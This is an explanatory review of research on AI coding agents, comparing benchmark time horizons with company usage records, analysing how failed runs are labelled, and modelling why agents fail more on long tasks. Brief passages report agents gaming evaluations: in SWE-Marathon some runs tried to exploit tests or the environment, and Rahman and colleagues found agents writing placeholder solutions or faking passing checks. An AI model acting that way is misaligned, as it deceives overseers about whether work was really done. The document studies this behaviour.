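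OpenAI also asked 28 of its researchers whether they would rather have help from its newest internal model or from a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. Infobae reports that 27 chose the newest model. The survey was small, the respondents work for the company that makes the model, and they would be supervising it themselves. Still, nearly all of them preferred it even though the engineer would have had far more than three hours. Some OpenAI researchers complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that needs close review.

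Comparing the agent's 46% with a person's success rate requires knowing how often people finish the same jobs in three hours. If the classifier's time estimates are right on average, the kind of person they assume would finish about half of typical three-hour jobs within three hours, only slightly more often than the agent. A person who could take four or five hours would succeed much more often.

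### Naam's case against the benchmarks

Naam draws a much harsher conclusion from the same records. He uses OpenAI's chart alongside a similar one, covering only one period, that Google DeepMind published when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

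For comparison, Naam estimates the 80% horizon that each company's models would have on METR's tasks. He bases his estimates on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, a score five points higher was associated with an 80% horizon twice as long. He estimates about nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times the horizon in its records, and about six hours for Google, which is 41 times the horizon in its records.

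The benchmark half of this comparison is an extrapolation, but it holds up reasonably well. Kwa and colleagues found that earlier models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours and the same ratio applies, its 80% horizon would be 7 to 10 hours. The gap is therefore probably real. It is harder to tell how much of it comes from agents being worse at real work, and how much from differences in what the two sets of figures measure.

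#### The required success rate

Suppose the tasks in OpenAI's two October groups typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to the two figures then gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes, but an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, the same as Naam's adjusted figure. At 50%, a 40-hour benchmark horizon is about 18 times as long as the one from OpenAI's records, roughly half the gap Naam reports.

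The choice of success rate also affects how fast the agents seem to be improving. Naam argues that real ability is falling further behind the forecasts, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The same rough curve, fitted to the March figures, gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes, which would mean it grew by less than a third in seven months. The 50% horizon, however, would still have grown substantially, from about 51 minutes to 133. That is a doubling every five months, slower than the 3.6 months METR now reports.

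The curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% figure extrapolates it to tasks much shorter than the ones measured. An unclear request can spoil a ten-minute job as easily as a three-hour one. Such failures lower the success rate on short tasks, and they can hold the 80% horizon down for a long time while the agent gets much better at long tasks. Naam's adjustment is meant to deal with this, and he says the remaining uncertainty does not change his conclusions much.

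#### Whose hours?

METR's human times are for people new to the code, whereas a researcher at OpenAI or Google usually knows the code and needs far less time for the same job. Naam accepts that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster than METR's times suggest, but says the gaps he reports are well above tenfold.

A factor of ten would remove most of each gap, shrinking a 33-fold gap to about 3.3-fold and a 41-fold gap to about fourfold. If OpenAI's researchers have the same 5- to 18-fold advantage over newcomers that METR's maintainers had over contractors, a job that takes an insider 16 minutes would take a newcomer between 80 minutes and almost five hours. The remaining gap would then be between two- and sevenfold.

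This correction works only if OpenAI's classifier estimates the time of someone who already knows the project. If it estimates a newcomer's time, the full gap remains. The estimate that newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long as insiders also comes from a handful of problems at one organisation. Even so, the correction makes a large difference to Greenblatt's claim, because the fair comparison there is with a newcomer. If a task on which an agent succeeds half the time takes an insider 2 hours 13 minutes, a newcomer would need about 11 hours even at the low end of the range. On that reading, agents at OpenAI are well ahead of a newcomer with three hours and roughly level with an insider.

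#### Which tasks?

The remaining gap is probably due mostly to the tasks. Witkin points out that METR's own researchers list ways their tasks are easier than real work. A program can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, few require the agent to conserve a limited resource, and few penalise a single mistake. Jobs inside a company often lack these advantages. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on those in METR's original collection. A project's maintainers may also reject code that passes the tests.

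The companies' records have their own selection problem, because they contain only the tasks employees chose to delegate. Employees may do the trivial jobs themselves, as well as the ones they expect an agent to ruin. The records also all come from AI research, where much of the code is private and unlike anything in a model's training data. An ordinary web application might be easier for an agent.

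Naam is right that a 40-hour benchmark horizon doesn't show that an agent can be left alone with a week of real work. His figures are weaker evidence that agents lose to a person with three hours, because much of the gap comes from requiring 80% success and possibly from measuring tasks by how long an expert takes.

### Tasks that take weeks

Agents still fail most of the time when the work is long enough. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in June, contains 20 tasks that experts estimated would take 40 to 400 hours each. In one, the agent must rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many computers, in a different programming language and pass about 3,600 tests. In others, it must write a C compiler, build a working copy of the workplace chat program Slack, or train a small language model to follow instructions more accurately.

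The agents had 2 to 10 hours per attempt, depending on the task. They could see some tests while they worked, but stricter, hidden tests decided the result. For some of the copied products, another agent also scored the finished program by using it on screen, and the submission received the lower of the two scores. A person had written a working solution to every task, so all of them were possible.

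Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold, including Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, with five attempts at each task. The 1,300 runs averaged 27 million tokens each. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs. In 13.8% of all runs, the agent tried to exploit the tests or the environment instead of doing the work as intended.

A low score on these projects is not evidence that agents lose to a person with three hours, because a person who stopped after three hours would have done less than a tenth of even the shortest project and would almost certainly score zero. So would most people who stopped after ten hours, the most time any agent had. The best agents failed at most of the projects, but they finished some that would take an expert at least a full working week, in a fraction of that time. Many of the projects also suit agents unusually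 well for their size, because the software already exists in another form and an agent can check its version against a published standard or a known product as it works.

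## What goes wrong in the runs that fail?

Success rates don't explain why agents fail, so researchers read the trajectories of failed runs, mark the first serious mistake in each and sort it into a category such as planning, tool use or reasoning. In 2023, agents often failed by repeating commands that did not work. More recent failures more often start with a wrong belief about the code or a plan that cannot succeed. It is harder to tell whether the agent could have known better, which would distinguish poor agentic skill from poor understanding.

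### How researchers label a failure

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the more careful definitions of a mistake. The agent must commit itself to something, which rules out just reading a file. The choice must be wrong on the evidence available at the time, which rules out a reasonable guess that turns out badly. It must also lead the work away from a solution. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled their disagreements.

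Later mistakes often follow from the first one. An agent that misunderstands a bug may then run a dozen failing commands. Counting every mistake equally would make it look as if the agent's main problem was running commands rather than misunderstanding the bug.

Sorting mistakes into categories is harder than finding them, because several categories can accurately describe the same mistake. Suppose an agent writes code for version 3 of a library when the machine has version 2. In the list of 88 categories that Rahman and colleagues used, this could be a false assumption (under reasoning) or a failure to check the state of the machine (under tools and environment). A reader who thinks the agent should have planned a check could also call it a skipped step (under planning).

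Researchers usually measure agreement between labellers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026), two of the authors labelled 400 failed attempts to answer questions about code. They chose the same underlying cause in 83.5% of cases. The published figures imply that chance alone would have given about 25%, so kappa was (0.835 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.78, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two agreed more on what was wrong with the answer, with a kappa of 0.86.

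Rahman and colleagues used two AI models to assign the categories. Agreement between them (kappa) was 0.81 on whether a mistake came early, midway or late in the run, 0.66 on its broad family, and only 0.30 on its exact category. Both models belong to Google's Gemini family, so models from different companies might agree even less. Rahman and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from single categories.

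Other studies had the same difficulty. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which covers multi-agent systems, experts' agreement on which component caused a failure was 0.72 on a similar scale, and their agreement on the step where it began was 0.64. *Pairing Matters* (2026) sorted 1,100 failed coding runs into just five types, and 316 still needed another round to settle a disagreement. In *ReCast* (2026), three leading models each tried to identify the step that caused the failure in 1,496 runs. All three agreed on 766 runs, while 384 had no majority and went to manual review.

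Even a unanimous label can be wrong. Rahman and colleagues compared six AI judges with human labels on failed software runs, and the best judge found the exact first mistake in 27% of the runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were both judges in *ReCast*, found it in 22% and 7%. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake almost half the time, so such judges are better at finding the rough area than the cause.

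*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a program that tests a suspected step more directly. It returns to that step, lets the same agent choose again, and measures how the outcomes change. The paper validates the program on synthetic cases with a known cause. This method can show which step mattered, but not whether the agent chose badly because it didn't look or because it didn't understand what it saw.

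### METR's labels for GPT-4 and o1

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues published a small comparison of failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and by the later o1. They sampled the runs and assigned each one by hand to exactly one category.

| Category | Meaning | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or tool choice | The plan could not work, or the tools did not suit it | 4 | 6 |
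| Incorrect mental arithmetic or reasoning | An error of logic or calculation at a crucial step | 6 | 7 |
| Premature abandonment | The agent submitted nonsense, or work it had not checked | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | The agent kept doing something that made no progress | 12 | 2 |
| Other | | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 31 | 32 |

Repetition fell from 39% of failures to 6%, a drop too large to be explained by the small samples. Premature abandonment rose from 26% to 50%, but that increase is less certain. Reasoning errors stayed at about a fifth of failures.

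The two sets of failures are not quite comparable. Kwa and colleagues point out that o1 succeeded at more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. The scaffold that scored o1's options before each step may also account for some of the improvement, since it could by itself stop a model from repeating a failing command.

In one transcript, GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash in a Python file and never fixed it, despite many attempts. On the same task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put code in the wrong place and then created duplicate functions, but it eventually gave up on the small edits and rewrote the whole file, which worked. GPT-4o failed another task because it misread a question about the tallest building in the world in 1972 and looked for the tallest one completed that year.

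Even the best models of the time often failed to look things up. Given a file in an unknown text encoding, they tried one encoding after another, and METR never saw an agent run the standard command for identifying the encoding. This command is widely documented, so the models probably knew it, and the failure looks like poor agentic skill.

### The same 500 bugs for 19 agents

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) studied far more runs, 9,374 in total, from 19 agents that combined 8 scaffolds with 14 models. Nearly every agent tried all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects, so the study could compare successes and failures on the same bug. In each task, the agent receives a bug report and the project's code, and tests check whether its patch (its change to the code) fixes the bug.

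#### Small fixes that no agent found

Every agent solved 29 of the tasks, none solved 55, and the results were mixed on the other 416. Twelve of the unsolved bugs needed only small patches, with no more than ten changed lines in a single file. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared these 12 with 25 similarly small fixes that every agent got right. The unsolved ones needed 4.8 changed lines on average and the solved ones 3.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

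Five of 90 features differed between the two groups of bugs at the 5% significance level. Chance alone would produce about that many, but the largest difference was much clearer than the 5% level requires, with the unsolved bugs having about twice as many tests for the patch to pass.

Mehtiyev and Assunção then read the best agents' attempts. The agents had found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in 10. In 10 cases they misjudged where or how widely to make the change, typically fixing the code where the symptom appeared instead of the code that caused it. In another case the agent abandoned a correct fix partway through, and in the last it knew too little about the typesetting language TeX. Mehtiyev and Assunção call the common problem a gap in "architectural reasoning", meaning a poor grasp of which part of a program is responsible for what.

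Human annotators had estimated that each of these bugs would take less than an hour to fix, and four of them less than 15 minutes. But Kwa and colleagues treat SWE-bench estimates as times for someone who knows the project, and a newcomer could need much longer. The study also has no human attempts for comparison. For one of the bugs, the agent made the fix suggested in the bug report, while the maintainers had redesigned the code. A skilled newcomer might well have made the suggested fix too. None of the 19 agents fixed any of these 12 bugs, so these failures are not typical.

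In larger jobs, finding the right code can be the main difficulty. *LoLBench* (2026) tested 28 agents on substantial development tasks in large software systems. The agents failed most often because they missed some of the relevant code, which was spread across the system, and less often because they made errors in editing it.

#### Habits that go with success

A long run is not in itself a sign that an agent is stuck. Earlier studies found that failed runs are longer than successful ones, and Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same for each of their 19 agents, whose failed runs were 14% to 112% longer. But agents fail more often on hard tasks, which take more steps even when the agent succeeds. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, the successful ones took more steps, averaging 44.0 against 39.6 for those that failed.

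Agents tended to solve more tasks when they waited longer before their first edit (correlation 0.68) and fewer when they spent more of their first ten steps editing (−0.78). Agents that tested more also tended to solve more tasks (0.50), though one solved 78% of the tasks with almost no testing.

Reading first and testing afterwards are agentic skills, so these results seem to favour agentic skill as the explanation. However, the correlations cover only 19 agents, and the better models probably had both better habits and better understanding. The agents also kept the same habits on easy and hard bugs. Claude 3 Opus, for example, started editing immediately on every task. A person would normally read more before attempting a complicated fix.

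#### Model or scaffold?

The model influenced the results more than the scaffold did. Among agents using the SWE-agent scaffold, success rates ranged from 15.1% with Claude 3 Opus to 66.6% with Claude 4 Sonnet. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared two scaffolds using the same model, success rates differed by 19.4 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. They conclude that scaffolds matter less as models improve.

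Their own results make that trend less clear. A third scaffold reached 76.8% with Claude 4 Sonnet, which widens the range for that model to about ten points. With Kimi K2, two scaffolds were 12 points apart. The range across models is wide partly because some were released more than a year apart. The model probably does matter more than the scaffold, but that doesn't show whether agentic skill or general ability is the limit, because a developer can train a model to be better at either.

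### One failed run, step by step

One of the 12 unsolved bugs is in matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On a high-resolution screen, such as a recent Mac's, matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution and stores the original value separately. When a user saves the figure for later use, matplotlib saves the doubled value. Loading the figure doubles that value again, so the resolution goes from 200 dots per inch to 400, then 800. The maintainers fixed this with three lines that restore the original value before saving.

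The best agent spent 61 steps on the bug. It began well, finding the file with the saving code and working out that the resolution was doubling. Its tool use was good enough to find the right code.

The agent then treated the doubling of the resolution as the bug, but matplotlib doubles it on purpose to suit the screen. The actual bug was that this temporary value ended up in the saved figure.

To prevent the doubling, the agent edited four files that control how matplotlib displays figures. The edits made sense given its diagnosis, but the diagnosis was wrong. An agent better at reviewing its own plans might have questioned why a problem with saving needed changes to four display files.

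Checking was the last step to fail. According to Mehtiyev and Assunção, the agents' patches for these bugs ran properly and passed the agents' own tests but failed the benchmark's. A useful test would have saved and reloaded a figure whose resolution had already doubled, then compared the resulting resolution with the original value, but an agent that believes the doubling is the bug has little reason to write that test.

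Readers using Rahman and colleagues' categories could disagree about whether to label this run a misdiagnosed cause, a flawed strategy or inadequate testing. The misdiagnosis came first, so poor understanding seems the best description, unless the model would have answered correctly when asked directly which part of the program should change. In that case, poor agency would be a better description. The run could also support Patel's explanation, since someone who had worked on matplotlib for a year would probably know how it handles screen resolution.

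Tool use was the obvious problem when GPT-4, an older model, tried to fix a different bug, which needed a one-line change in the web framework Django. GPT-4 found the right file, but its edits produced 28 syntax errors in 36 actions, and it never ran the project's tests. Claude 4 Sonnet fixed the bug in 37 actions using the same scaffold. It read the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit and checked it several times.

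### Do agents notice their mistakes?

Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs: 565 on software bugs, 1,851 on tasks in a command-line terminal and 102 on biological data analysis. They classified 6,967 mistakes from the software and terminal runs.

Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetition, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. Most of the faulty actions in a failed run therefore result from an earlier mistake. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake only about one time in seven.

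In the software runs, agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. In the terminal runs, which Rahman and colleagues call computer use, agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. They attribute the difference to better feedback in software projects, where tests reveal errors the agent missed and confirm that repairs worked. Without such feedback, an agent can notice a mistake and still not find a way to fix it.

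Another of their results supports this. Within each of these two kinds of task, agents that noticed their mistake were at most two percentage points more likely to recover than agents that did not, so noticing alone seems to help little.

But the study did not vary the feedback on otherwise identical tasks, so the terminal tasks may have been harder. Some of them also involved software engineering, and none required an agent to click around a desktop. Rahman and colleagues call the contrast "directional" because the samples are small. If they are right, agents should do worse at software work that has few tests, and benchmark results would overstate how well agents correct themselves.

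Half of the failed software runs had no single decisive mistake. They failed because several weak decisions added up, so an analysis of first mistakes leaves them out. In 71% of failed software runs, the last step looked correct, so someone who read only the end of the record would have seen no sign of trouble.

*Failure as a Process* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 1,794 runs by command-line coding agents on 89 tasks. Most failures were epistemic, meaning they came from what the agent believed or did not know. They typically began early and often stayed hidden until it was too late to recover. Rahman and colleagues also found early mistakes in their terminal runs, where the median first mistake came at step 7 and the median failed run lasted 24 steps. In their software runs, the median first mistake came later, at step 14, and the median failed run lasted 23 steps.

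### Does the mix change as tasks get longer?

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or by joining several tasks together. For web and operating-system tasks, they started with ones that GPT-5-mini reliably solved, so that failures on the longer versions would be due to the extra length. They also used database queries and a simulation of two robot arms. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet produced 3,132 runs, of which 1,995 failed.

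An AI judge sorted the failures into seven categories. Planning errors accounted for 95% of failures with the robot arms, 79% with databases and 75% on the web. On operating-system tasks, the closest of the four to software engineering, they accounted for only 37%. Another 26% of those failures came from misunderstood instructions, 17% from problems with the environment and 15% from memory limits.

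Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, and that larger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. They break failures down by task type and model but not by task length, so it is unclear how much the mix changes as tasks get longer. Memory limits caused 18% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2% of Claude 4 Sonnet's, while Claude had more trouble with the environment.

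The "planning error" category is very broad. It covers both dividing a task into the wrong parts and running a single bad command, even one that crashes because of a syntax error. A high share of planning errors is therefore weak evidence that agents cannot plan. The labels are also uncertain. On a sample of 40 runs, agreement (kappa) was 0.61 between two human experts but 0.84 between the AI judge and one person, so the judge may have matched one person's reading of the categories.

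### Agency, understanding or either?

The table sorts the recurring failures by the explanation they fit best. The software runs in these studies used models released in 2025 or earlier, so the trends may not hold for the newest agents.

| Recurring failure | Looks like | Is it shrinking? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a failed action | Poor agency | Yes |
| Writing invalid edits or commands | Poor agency | Yes, but still common after an earlier mistake |
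| Editing before reading the code | Poor agency | Probably |
| Stopping early or checking too little | Poor agency | No clear sign |
| Fixing a symptom and leaving its cause | Poor understanding | No clear sign |
| Lacking general technical knowledge | Poor understanding | Already uncommon |
| Acting on an untested assumption | Either | Unknown |
| Choosing a strategy that cannot work | Either | Unknown |
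| Missing relevant code or forgetting a constraint | Either | Varies by model |

A type of failure can become less common and still make up a larger share of the remaining failures. Suppose an agent used to fail 80 tasks out of 100, eight of them because of poor checking, and now fails 20, five of them because of poor checking. The number of these failures has fallen, but their share has risen from 10% to 25%. This may have happened with premature abandonment between GPT-4 and o1.

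The clearest improvements are in basic agency. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, found substantial progress in choosing a tool for a single step, in short web tasks and in narrow coding tasks. It also found that agents able to do each part of a job often fail at the whole job. Repetition still accounted for a tenth of the failed runs in *Debugging the Debuggers*.

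Agents are held back by a lack of technical knowledge less often than people are. On the tasks from METR's own code, contractors sometimes had to ask what a tool was, while the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the codebase. Missing knowledge of the subject explains the failure on only one of the 12 small bugs that no agent fixed. More often, agents don't understand how the parts of a particular program fit together.

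Cheating does not fit the table well, because an agent that cheats may understand the task and act skilfully, but towards the wrong goal. Rahman and colleagues found agents that wrote placeholder solutions or faked a passing check, mostly on open-ended tasks with no automatic test to expose them. Agents in SWE-Marathon sometimes tried to exploit its tests.

The hardest failures to interpret are those that could come from a lack of either agentic skill or general ability. They include the most common mistake in the study by Rahman and colleagues, choosing a high-level strategy that cannot work. An agent may choose such a strategy because it never compared alternatives or because it could not have recognised a better one. Asking the model to choose a strategy as a separate question would help distinguish these explanations, but none of the three large studies did this.

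## Do small errors add up as tasks get longer?

The simplest explanation for why agents fail more often as tasks get longer is that a longer task offers more chances to slip. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 90% chance of completing ten steps without an error, but only a 37% chance of completing a hundred. It would do badly at long tasks without having any particular weakness at them. But random slips seem to account for perhaps a third of GPT-5's failed runs on tasks of about two hours. Most of the others come from tasks that it fails every time.

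### A constant risk of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of a task, counted in human task time. Its chance of success is then

p = 2^(−t/H)

where t is the human task time and H is the agent's 50% horizon. H works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. The agent completes half of the tasks of length H, a quarter of those twice as long and an eighth of those three times as long.

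H is the only number in the formula that describes the agent, so it determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is H × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 times H, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of H. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, so its 99% horizon would be two minutes.

A task would produce this curve if it were a series of subtasks and the agent had to succeed at all of them. An agent that could go back and fix a failed subtask would do better than the curve predicts. Ord therefore took the curve's reasonable fit to METR's early results as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, though he called the results "merely suggestive".

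In a model like this, small improvements have large effects. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of steps an agent can complete at success rate s as ln s / ln q, where q is its chance of getting a single step right. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5% accuracy, the number rises to about 138, and at 99.9% to about 693. A gain in general capability that hardly shows on one-step questions could therefore multiply the length of the tasks an agent can do. If small errors fully explained why agents do worse on long tasks, there would be little need to assume a separate agentic skill.

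### Does the model predict the 80% horizon?

The constant-risk model predicts that if GPT-5's 50% horizon is 137 minutes, its 80% horizon should be 44 minutes, but METR's figure was 26 minutes. The table makes the same comparison for other models, using the horizons already given.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the risk is constant | Reported 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 30 min | 20 min |
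| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 26 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 h or more | about 5 h or more | 4 h |

All four reported horizons are shorter than the model predicts, but no single row is decisive. For GPT-5's 80% horizon, the model predicts 44 minutes, which is within the 95% interval of 8 to 65 minutes given by a comment in *tdko's Shortform*. The rows are also not independent tests, because the agents attempted many of the same tasks. Errors in the human times make 80% horizons look too short, but raising GPT-5's by 20% to correct for this gives only 31 minutes.

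The constant-risk model is too optimistic about short tasks and too pessimistic about long ones. METR's logistic curve gives GPT-5 a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task. If a three-hour task were three such tasks in a row, with independent errors, the chance of completing all three would be 30%, but the curve gives 44%. For eight-hour tasks, the constant-risk model predicts 9% and METR's curve 26%. At three hours, the constant-risk model predicts 40%, close to METR's 44%, so the choice between them matters little for Greenblatt's comparison, though it matters more for explaining why agents fail.

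### Tasks that fail every time

Repeated runs of the same task give a sharper test. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and never solved another third.

GPT-5 got the same result in all six of METR's runs on two thirds of the tasks in this range. Independent slips would not produce this pattern if tasks of the same length carried the same risk. Under the constant-risk model, GPT-5 would have a 40% to 63% chance of success on each of these tasks, and would get the same result in all six runs on only 3% to 7% of them.

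The pattern extends beyond GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian looked at every set of repeated runs by 26 AI systems and found that 83% of the sets were all successes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates that the fitted curves predict, about 60% of the sets would have been. Even 60% is high, because agents nearly always pass the shortest tasks and often fail every attempt at the longest.

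Consistent results could come from a faulty task or a server problem that spoils several runs at once. METR found a few faulty tasks, but too few to account for a third of the range. Zhao checked for server problems by comparing runs launched together with runs launched at different times. Runs launched together did not clearly agree more often, but the test would probably have missed a small effect.

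A better explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a particular agent. GPT-5 would need a half-life of about 12 hours on a two-hour task to have an even chance of passing it in all six attempts. An even chance of failing all six would require a half-life under 40 minutes, so a single half-life cannot describe both kinds of task.

Longer tasks also have more requirements, any one of which may be beyond the agent. For example, an agent may be unable to work out how two programs interfere when they run at the same time, and a three-hour task is more likely to depend on that than a ten-minute one. If every extra stretch of work had the same chance of containing a requirement the agent cannot meet, average success would fall along exactly the curve Ord proposed. Yet each task would turn out the same way on every run, because the agent either can meet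 all its requirements or cannot. The curve alone therefore does not show whether agents make random errors or lack something that certain tasks need.

Running an agent again helps more when its failures are independent. If it succeeds half the time and its failures are independent, at least one of three attempts will succeed 88% of the time. If it instead always passes a third of the tasks, always fails another third and has even odds on the rest, that falls to 63%.

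### Does the risk fall as a run goes on?

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant risk. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long people or machines last, to METR's results. With H still standing for the 50% horizon, it can be written as

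p = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

When k is 1, this is the constant-risk model. The risk per minute falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, GPT-5's predicted 80% horizon is 21 minutes, which is closer to METR's 26 than the constant-risk prediction was.

The lower k for people would give them an advantage on very long tasks. If people had the same 137-minute horizon as GPT-5, they would complete about 33% of eight-hour tasks, while an agent with that horizon and a k of 0.6 would complete 23%. On ten-minute tasks the agent would lead, 87% to 77%. Ord concluded that an important gap remains between people and agents on long tasks. But METR's payment scheme encouraged contractors to abandon tasks, so the contractors' curve is a doubtful guide to how people work when they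 intend to finish.

A more basic problem with using these curves to show what happens during a run is that METR's longer tasks are different tasks from its shorter ones. A mix of easy and hard tasks can make a constant risk of failure appear to fall. Suppose an agent never fails on half of the tasks and has a 50% risk of failure in every half hour on the other half. It would complete 75% of half-hour tasks, 62.5% of one-hour tasks and 56% of 90-minute tasks. The share of successes lost with each extra half hour would fall from 25% to 17% to 10%, even though the risk on each task stayed the same.

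Zhao proved that a curve like METR's cannot rule out a constant or even a rising risk within each task, however precisely METR measures it. Repeated runs can provide more evidence. If the risk is constant within each task, requiring two successful runs has the same effect as doubling the task's length, since two runs carry twice the risk. This holds even if some tasks are much riskier than others, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. If each task always turns out the same way, requiring a second success has no effect. For a typical model with a horizon of at least 100 minutes, Zhao's estimates imply that requiring two successes had the same effect as making the task 1.3 to 1.4 times as long.

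Taken literally, this would mean that the risk rises as an agent works. In METR's original collection, the risk appeared to rise for all five of the strongest models. In the enlarged collection it appeared to rise for nine out of ten, but not clearly for any of them once Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually timed. The results also depend on assumptions that cannot be checked with METR's data. They are better evidence that agents tend to repeat their successes and failures than that risk rises during a run. Either way, Hamilton's curve does not establish that agents become more reliable during a run.

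Many errors made during a run do not cause it to fail. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined pairs of errors in which the agent had recovered from the first without help. The agent also recovered from 57% of the later errors, with a rate of 76% when the two errors were of the same type and 48% when they were of different types. The rate may be higher for errors of the same type because the agent learned something useful from its first recovery, or because errors of that type are easier to fix. Either explanation conflicts with a simple model in which the first error makes the run fail. So do the software runs labelled by Rahman and colleagues, in which agents usually solved the task despite an early mistake they had missed.

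### Other reasons long tasks are harder

Long tasks differ from short ones in more than the number of steps. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split them up. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Random failure is therefore one of at least five possible explanations for why agents do worse on longer tasks.

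| Explanation | What a longer task adds | Type of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Choices about design that are hard to specify or score | Mostly general capability |
| Narrow expertise | Specialist know-how that is hard to pick up from a quick search | General capability, or learning on the job if only the team has the know-how |
| Random failure | More steps, each with a small risk | Either |
| Drift from training conditions | A long record of the agent's own work, unlike most of its training | Agency |
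| Time management | Decisions about how to divide time and computing power, and when to drop an approach | Agency |

Taste probably matters more in real work than in METR's original tasks, where a program checks whether the result is good enough. Poor taste is consistent with the poor evaluation designs that models produced for METR in November 2026. If a model is shown two designs and cannot tell which is better, it lacks general capability, and a better scaffold would not help much.

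Researchers rarely found missing technical knowledge among the failures they labelled, although a lack of expertise would explain why an agent fails some tasks every time. Expertise is more likely to limit agents on a company's private code, where the knowledge they lack may not be public.

Time management hardly matters for a five-minute script, but on an eight-hour machine learning problem the agent has to decide which experiments to run with limited computing power and when to abandon one that isn't working. A model may have learned that it should change course after several failures and still not do so during a run. That is poor agentic skill, and if the habit is stable, it can make the agent fail the same task every time, so consistent failure doesn't prove poor understanding.

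Developers probably train models on many more short tasks than long ones, because short tasks are easier to create and cheaper to run. Hours into a job, a model may be working from a record of its earlier steps that is unlike anything in its training. If it could do the next step correctly from a clean start but gets it wrong after a long run, the limit is agentic skill rather than general ability. Researchers have tested one version of this by checking how models perform when the record contains mistakes.

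### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

Language models learn to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a record full of errors may be another error. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. To test it, they designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the experimenters name a word, and the model must look up its number and add it to a running total.

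Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake when it had to answer without reasoning first. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the session went on, so the risk of a mistake was not constant.

The fall in accuracy could have come from the length of the record or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect, so length alone did little to lower their accuracy. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. Increasing model size reduced the effect of length but not the effect of errors.

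Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, however, were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors did not lower their accuracy. Modern coding agents generally use models that reason this way, so the result suggests that self-conditioning should be a smaller problem for them.

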